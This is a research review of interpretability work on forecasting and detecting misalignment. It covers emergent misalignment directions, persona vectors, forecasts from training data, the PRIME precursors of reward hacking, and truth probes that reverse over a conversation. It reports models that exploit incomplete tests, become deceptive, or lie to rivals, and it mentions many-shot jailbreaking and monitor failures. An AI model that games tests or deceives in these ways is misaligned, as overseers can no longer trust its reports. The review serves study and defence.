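In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered with features picked at random from among those that had risen most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, while a fifth of the features selected by meaning did. How much a feature had risen did not predict its effect, so an auditor who looked only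 at the largest changes would mostly find irrelevant features.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice and ranked the heads by how much each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have computed:

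| Bad advice | Misaligned answers | With top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine prompts, but for each model the top five heads beat all ten random sets.

Rao and colleagues' negative result is about the path an adapter takes through training. They didn't test any of these directions, features or heads, so their result doesn't contradict the steering experiments.

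### When the direction is not the whole cause

Drake and Eberstadt found that the shared direction matters more in some kinds of training than in others. In Qwen2.5-32B, a LoRA adapter trained on insecure code moved activations towards a misalignment direction, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. Training all the weights on the same data moved activations away from that direction, and 0.3% of answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter cannot easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on a persona the model already has.

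Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, caused broad misalignment even when it updated all the weights. Steering the model away from the direction during that training raised the misalignment rate from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while steering along random directions caused no increase. The models apparently had other ways to become misaligned. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a related failure, in which penalising selected features prevented misalignment for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training. The features may have changed meaning, or the model may have become misaligned through directions that the penalty didn't cover.

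Two other interventions worked better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations were used to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have stopped it from learning much from the data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) instead pruned a small set of weights before fine-tuning. The pruned models still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but it spread less to other domains.

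### Signs that come before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues provide the most promising evidence that an internal measure can reveal problems that a behavioural test misses. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

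These comparisons use separately trained models, so they don't show that the feature rises first within a single run. The behavioural test also counted only answers with malicious intent or illegal or unethical advice, so a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to a misaligned answer, might also have risen at 5%.

Nadaf measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, which can change long before the model writes anything harmful. The first training step on insecure code raised this difference slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. For each group of test questions, the size of this first change also predicted how far the difference would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

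The first step is of little use to a developer as a warning, though. It mostly predicted which questions are easily shifted by any fine-tuning, and a first step on ordinary chat data pushed the measure in the misaligned direction more efficiently than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers no more often than those trained on the educational version.

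## Forecasting unwanted behaviour from internal measurements

An internal measurement counts as a forecast only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must fix the measure and its threshold beforehand, take the measurement while the unwanted behaviour is still absent, and predict the behaviour better than they could from simpler evidence, such as how often the model already misbehaves or an inspection of the training data. The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built for emergent misalignment mostly detected existing misalignment rather than forecasting it.

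A forecast is most useful before training, when developers can still change the data. If it comes during training, they can at least stop the run.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). It is the difference between a model's mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that show its opposite. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the original result as a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expresses the trait. The correlation alone isn't a forecast, because measuring the movement requires the fine-tuned model. *Knowingly Wrong* also mentions the proposal to use the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

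Projection difference needs only the original model. For a prompt x in the training data, let y be the response the model would learn from and y′ the response it already gives. If a(x, y) is the activation for a prompt and response together, and v is the persona vector, then

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here is an invented example with v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Prompt | Activation, training response | Activation, model's own response | Projections | Difference |
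| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 5) | (0, 5) | 7 and 4 | 3 |
| B | (5, 5) | (4, 5) | 7 and 6.4 | 0.6 |

The two training responses lie equally far along the trait direction. But the model already answers prompt B in much the same way, so training on that example should change it less. A dataset's score is the average difference along this direction between its training responses and the model's own answers.

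*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why this might work. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal and colleagues applied one to the activation along v, and simplifying it gave them projection difference. One of the simplifications assumes that a shift in the activations for a training prompt produces the same shift for any other prompt. This assumption should be more accurate when the prompts are similar.

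Their experiments fit this explanation. They mixed ordinary and flawed training examples in equal parts, ranked the examples by several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. A judge model then rated how "evil" the new model's answers were. Methods that use projections worked better than influence functions when the flawed examples were bad medical advice or misaligned opinions, which resemble the test questions. When the flawed examples were mistaken solutions to maths problems, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. Projection difference was about eight times as fast, though, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples.

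Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors on a much wider range of traits. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained four open base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and measured how this affected each model's support for the other values. They scored an increase in support as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. If a model sided with a value in 60% of dilemmas before training and 70% afterwards, the score was 0.25.

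To predict these scores, they computed a direction for each value in the untrained model and measured how similar the directions were. The best methods using activations, which include persona vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. The highest possible was about 0.89, because the similarity measure is symmetric and the effects of training are not. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Using an ordinary text-embedding model to compare example responses did considerably better, but still significantly worse than using activations. Activations therefore add information, although a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

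A monitor that uses only one persona vector can also raise many false alarms. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, a monitor based on a single "evil" vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones, far more than when they used their seven trait directions together.

### Simulating training with the data's average activation

Persona vectors require someone to choose a trait and collect examples of it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start from the training data instead. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour from data Data2Behavior. Their method runs each of the n training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the final token:

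h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

new activation = a + αh

The number α sets the strength of the change, which is made at every layer using a separate average for each. The altered model's answers then serve as a prediction of what fine-tuning would produce.

The main tests used data that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference, for example for pandas. The researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in what remained. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each favourite:

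| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. For Reagan, the method predicted a modest rise, but the preference became almost total. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced that preference even further, to 0.8%, so something about fine-tuning itself removed it, and the average activation did not capture this effect.

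Even the successes are not forecasts in the strict sense, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer could not tell which value was best without training the model. The prediction depends heavily on α. In one test with 32 of the Reagan examples, it was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model's text tends to break down. They also treated small changes as no change, using a threshold that varied with the model and task, so the clean results on ordinary data are weak evidence about false alarms.

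The method did worse at comparing safety risks. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of attack prompts before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning (%) | Predicted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, including safety topics | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| Secure code | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The method correctly predicted a rise in every case, but it ranked both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, when the opposite was true. For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting the average at strength 2 raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did. Some of the predicted rise may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from what it would learn from the data.

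The method's main advantage is speed. The panda prediction took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But a language model can also make predictions just by reading the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a problem such as deception. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

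Chen, Lee and colleagues then built a forecaster in which an AI agent inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the problem arose in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already chooses the bad answer. The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out datasets and held-out, stronger models. It does not use activations, so it is a natural baseline for methods that do.

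### PRIME

Reward hacking often starts rare and then spreads, so researchers can look for warnings of it during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. The researchers kept a complete set out of training to check whether a program really worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

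They proposed that a model acquires a particular ability before it starts hacking regularly. They call it PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title, and divide it into three components:

- Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program solves the task.
- Proxy recognition is predicting whether the incomplete tests would accept it.
- Exploit reasoning is identifying how a program could pass those tests without solving the task.

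To measure the components, Beigi and colleagues assembled a fixed diagnostic set of problems with finished programs, which were correct, partly correct, hacks or ordinary failures. They asked every checkpoint the same three questions about each program, one per component, without showing it any test results. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. Because the programs never change, any change in the ratings must come from the model being trained. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the answers revealed was missing from the model's own chain of thought.

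The forecasting score, which comes entirely from this questioning, is the share of hacks in the diagnostic set for which all three ratings are at least 4. Beigi and colleagues used activations separately, to track the components inside the model and test whether they affect its behaviour. They recorded activations at step 200, at the end of each question and before the model answered. For each component, they computed the difference-of-means direction between answers rated 4 or 5 and answers rated 0 or 1, which they call a concept vector. They then kept these vectors fixed and projected every checkpoint's activations onto them.

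The components emerged in the same order by both methods:

| Component | Step when it appears in activations | Step when it appears in answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. The activations appear to change slightly before the answers do, but the concept vectors come from step 200, when the model was already hacking, so nobody could have used them to give a warning in time. To do that, a developer would need vectors from an earlier run that still worked on the new one.

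The forecasting score doesn't have this problem, because the questions are the same from the start. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Beigi and colleagues call that threshold descriptive and say nearby thresholds give the same ordering. The 40-step lead therefore describes completed runs and isn't a test of an alarm set in advance.

They also checked whether the score predicts anything that current behaviour does not. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by their current hacking rate and their score, then looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

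| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked often but had a low score. This is good evidence that the questions measure something the current hacking rate does not.

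The current rate is a fairly weak baseline, though. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, also found that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over, but they predicted the timing well from other behavioural data. Their simulator gives each training problem a probability of producing a correct answer, a hack or something else. It learns how these probabilities change from a few completed training runs, then simulates a new run. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacks would make up half the attempts of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The two studies used different models and problems, so they don't show which method is better, but a new internal measure should have to beat a simulator like this one.

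### Ability and inclination

A high PRIME score shows that a model can recognise and explain a flaw in the tests, but not that it is inclined to exploit the flaw. Around step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of its attempts, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so anyone relying on the score alone would have expected hacking to continue. The score was still informative about what would happen if the flawed reward returned. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, sustained hacking came back within 22 steps.

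The relation between score and behaviour also varied across models. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a score of 0.82 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 0.62, yet both hacked at a rate of 48%. A score threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The ablation provides some evidence that the ability contributes to hacking. Removing all three concept vectors from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on programming problems outside the flawed test setting fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%. However, the model wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests, and more that failed them. Beigi and colleagues therefore don't consider the ablation a clean remedy for hacking.

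They also asked each checkpoint questions used to test for emergent misalignment, which have nothing to do with programming. The PRIME score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers between checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate to some extent. The score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did, which is more suggestive. But misalignment might follow from the hacking rather than from the ability that PRIME measures.

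### Predicting behaviour in new situations

PRIME predicts hacking in the kind of task the model is training on. Developers also want to know what a model will do in situations its training never covered. Developmental Cognitive Interpretability, a research agenda from 2026, aims to predict this by modelling how training shapes a system's goals, beliefs and motivations. It treats these as a small number of variables that explain behaviour, without requiring each to correspond to a direction or feature inside the model.

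The agenda assumes that behaviour in new situations has some structure and that a few interpretable variables can capture it. It also assumes that researchers can use information about the training alone to predict how those variables change, and that findings from some systems will apply to similar systems with different training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the idea on 298 small networks that navigate mazes. Each network learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many were then trained to reach a different object. Brown and Young then put each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, to see which object it would reach first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted separately for each network, predicted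 the more frequent choice for 90% of pairs held out of the fit.

Their method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed target by adding equally to its colour and its shape. Suppose the target is 2, and an agent trains first on red crosses and then on red diamonds:

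| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After red diamonds | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent's latest training was on red diamonds, but it would still prefer a red cross. "Diamond" gained only 0.5 because "red" already supplied half the target. Brown and Young also found in their agents that values from the first stage persisted and that a feature shared by both goals made it harder to learn new ones. The full method also estimates how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour.

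When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so there is limited evidence that the method captures the effect of training history. The experiments used one network architecture and one random seed per agent. Brown and Young also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for more complicated goals. Whether the approach works for language models is still unknown.

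### False alarms, unfamiliar failures and larger models

A forecaster can perform well above chance and still raise mostly false alarms. In the test by Chen, Lee and colleagues, about 22% of cases showed the problem being forecast. Their forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a set balanced evenly between cases with and without the problem. Suppose its accuracy is the same for both kinds of case. Out of 100 cases in the original mix, it would catch about 15 of the 22 problems and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 78, so roughly six in ten alarms would be false. The share of false alarms would be higher for rarer problems.

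Unfamiliar failures are even harder to forecast. A persona vector measures a trait that someone has already named, and PRIME's diagnostic set contains hacks that the researchers already knew how to recognise. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on unfamiliar training data by refitting it without certain datasets. Without the three sets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, the only other set that misaligned every model, it missed 68%. The monitor may work on new topics, but it seems to need many examples of models becoming misaligned.

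*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts only dozens of previously known datasets with surprising effects on behaviour. It introduces 6,575 more, covering eight behaviours. Researchers can use these datasets to test their predictions.

The experiments with activations used open models of at most about 32 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about the largest commercial models. Even a modest change of model can make a monitor fail. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. A simpler linear version missed 34.5%. Refitting the monitor on the larger model's own training runs reduced its misses to 16.4%, but this requires a developer to first produce misaligned versions of the new model to fit it on.

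## How representations change over a conversation

The forecasts above are about changes to a model's weights. During a conversation only the activations change, but this can still make a measurement unreliable. For example, a direction that separates true from false answers at the first message may not separate them at the fiftieth.

### Learning a grid from a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* how far context alone can reorganise a model's activations. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They produced a long sequence by repeatedly stepping from a word to a random neighbour, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. To predict the next word well, the model has to put its probability on the neighbours of the current word.

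Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and measured whether neighbours on the grid were also close together in activation space:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, fell as the sequence grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The grid was visible in a plot of the average activations along their two main axes of variation.

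The new structure doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main axes still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared along the third and fourth axes.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model first reorganises its activations and then uses them to predict the next word. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads can solve the task by copying, because any word that followed "milk" earlier must be its neighbour. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut the probability on valid words from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut the probability to about 0.30 and destroyed the grid, while removing 32 random heads left the probability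 at about 0.85.

Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation comes to include a little information about its neighbours. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors produced the same grid, so the grid could be a by-product of copying. This doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the sequence, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

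Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found that the model represented the two layouts in separate sets of directions. They also copied the final token's activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, and the model began to favour grid neighbours, including pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. Copying by induction heads could also explain this result, because in late layers the final token's activation already contains the prediction, which those heads could have copied from the grid prompt. Their steering result is harder to explain by copying, because adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered 45% of the preference for grid neighbours, while control directions had almost no effect.

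Models may not be able to use the grid even when it is present in their representations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the basic effect in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, but the models had trouble with tasks that can't be solved by copying a neighbour, such as naming the word two places away. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models do use the grid after seeing complete solved examples.

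### Context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat changes like these as updates to a model's beliefs. By a belief they mean the probability the model gives to a hidden concept, such as that it should answer as a psychopath would. Each earlier exchange that fits the concept counts as evidence for it, and steering changes how probable the concept was to begin with. For N matching exchanges and steering of strength m, their formula is

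log odds of the concept = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The constant b sets the starting point, γ the weight of the evidence, α how quickly further examples lose value, and a the effect of steering. With invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and steering that adds 1 to the log odds:

| Matching exchanges | Log odds | Probability | Log odds, steered | Probability, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
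| 4 | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 3 | 95% |

Steering moves the crossover from 16 exchanges to 9. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the crossover points. The crossover matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, because a few more examples near that point can change most of the model's answers.

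The fit is impressive, but it covers only yes/no questions and averages over many prompts. It also infers the belief from the model's answers, so it can't show whether anything inside the model changed other than its readiness to give those answers. And it assumes that steering has the same effect at any context length.

### A factuality direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured activations during more natural exchanges, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model. They assembled yes/no questions with "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting "yes". Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned a particular conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"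 (subjective experiences).

For each question, the researchers supplied first one answer and then the other, and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents an answer even if it would never give it. They used logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for testing. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

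margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. An invented example with one question:

| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the conversation | +2 | −1 | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| After the conversation | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 |

The margin is positive if the direction still ranks the factual answers higher overall, and negative if it now ranks them lower. It measures the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't change if both shift by the same amount.

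The first test used a short prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two wrong answers as examples. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. These directions may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which in ordinary prompts is the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling each question by its true answer.

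They then applied this sturdier direction to two longer conversations. One, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither script. The researchers simply presented each one as its own earlier conversation, and its answers changed as follows:

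| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The activations changed along with the answers. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. A developer who checked the probe on general facts would have found it working, even though it now scored the false claims about chakras as more factual than the true ones. The chakras result is stronger evidence than the consciousness result, because the consciousness test counts a denial of experience as the factual answer, which is disputable.

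Several variations help to show what causes the reversal:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the script as possible, the result was similar. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on a script from another source.
- In a scripted debate, two copies of a language model argued for and against their own consciousness. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
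- Appending one exchange to the chakras script, in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin much of the way back but left it below zero.
- When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one, the margin changed much less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. One about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more.

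The partial recovery after the correction resembles a finding in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026). When a conversation starts or stops showing some behaviour, the activations often rotate only part of the way to their new position, and earlier turns continue to influence later ones.

The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may make less use of its context. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance even with no conversation. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels, did worse than the probe trained with labels. After a long conversation, it often scored below chance even on general facts.

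The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the point just before the answer to predict whether it would be "yes". Adding this direction made the model say "yes" more often to the chakras questions when there was no conversation before them, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. In the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect at the start and the end. The constant a in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues would have to change sign during the chakras conversation, so the formula needs at least one more term to cover such cases.

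### Belief, role or mislabelled direction

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the reversal as role-play, with the model's activations adapting to whichever role the conversation suggests. The conversation might instead have changed what the model believes, but the debate is evidence against this, since a belief wouldn't normally reverse whenever the speaker changes. The weak effect of fiction is also evidence against it, although a model might have good reason to give less weight to a story than to a conversation. Other researchers measure the role more directly, along a direction called the assistant axis.

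Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, complicate the role-play reading. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and applied a truth probe to claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. With a system prompt, the model answered in character whenever they asked who it was, but the probe still scored the claims as false. Prompting did raise the scores of claims the character would have believed relative to comparable claims the character would have rejected.

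Changes to the weights could have a larger effect. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones, fine-tuning on answers in character raised the scores of the false claims by only 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned on answers in character.

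Playing a role usually leaves a truth probe's output unchanged, but in Gemma the output reversed. Sturgeon and colleagues probed whole statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed a single "yes" or "no" after a conversation in which the assistant had already made the false claims. The reversal might have occurred because a direction fitted to one-word answers tracks both factuality and whether the answer is consistent with what the assistant has been saying.

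*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily this mislabelling can happen. In the paper's game, a model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If researchers fit a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the data can't show which one the probe has learned. On a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true value was still present in the activations. But this second probe may only have read a stored copy of the value from the prompt.

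Like the rival conversations, the opposite-day examples in the study by Lampinen and colleagues separate the true answer from the expected one, but in only one kind of context. A direction that tracks the true answer in those examples can still track something else after the assistant has spent several turns promoting chakras.

Other studies found that truth probes work only in some settings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, including factual, logical and ethical, but fail on sycophantic lies and on lies told when the situation calls for inverted answers. It concludes that models have both general and narrow truth directions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that adding context changes the direction separating true from false statements, and that relevant context usually changes it more than random text does.

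Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then used the same probe when the user asked again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. The probe therefore seemed to track the answer the model settled on, rather than whether that answer was correct. However, the pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the six models Tran tested.

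On this evidence, the reversal in Gemma most likely comes from a change of role combined with a direction that only partly tracks truth. A change of belief remains possible, and Lampinen and colleagues can't rule it out by measuring activations after the answer, when the activations can no longer affect it. A useful test would be to fit a new probe on several kinds of misleading conversation and apply it to a kind not used in the fitting. If the probe still ranked the true answers higher, the information would have been in the activations all along. The practical problem for probes on deployed models is the same under all three explanations.

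### Separating slow changes from fast ones

Sparse autoencoders may have the same problem, even though they don't require anyone to choose a concept or label examples. Researchers usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text, and the results from Gemma call that into question. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) identifies a separate assumption in how the autoencoders are trained.

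The training loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token, with nothing to connect one token to the next. In Bayesian terms, a penalty corresponds to a prior, an assumption about which feature strengths are likely before seeing the data. Because the penalties simply add up, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

This is the formula for independent events. Using it means assuming that the features at one token give no information about those at the next, and that about as many features are needed at the start of a text as at the end. The resulting features can still be correlated, but training does not encourage correlation.

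Lubana and colleagues found that real activations don't fit these assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe them rose steadily with position in the text, and the correlations between tokens also depended on position. The previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. An autoencoder that can use only 50 features per token has to leave something out if the activations late in a text need 80. It may then describe two very similar activations with different sets of features, so that a smooth change looks like a series of jumps.

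Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation xₜ into two parts that share a dictionary D:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention layer computes the predictable part, pₜ, as a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes what remains, the novel part nₜ. Training minimises

‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)

where R is the sparsity penalty. Since it applies only to the novel part, the predictable part can grow as the context accumulates.

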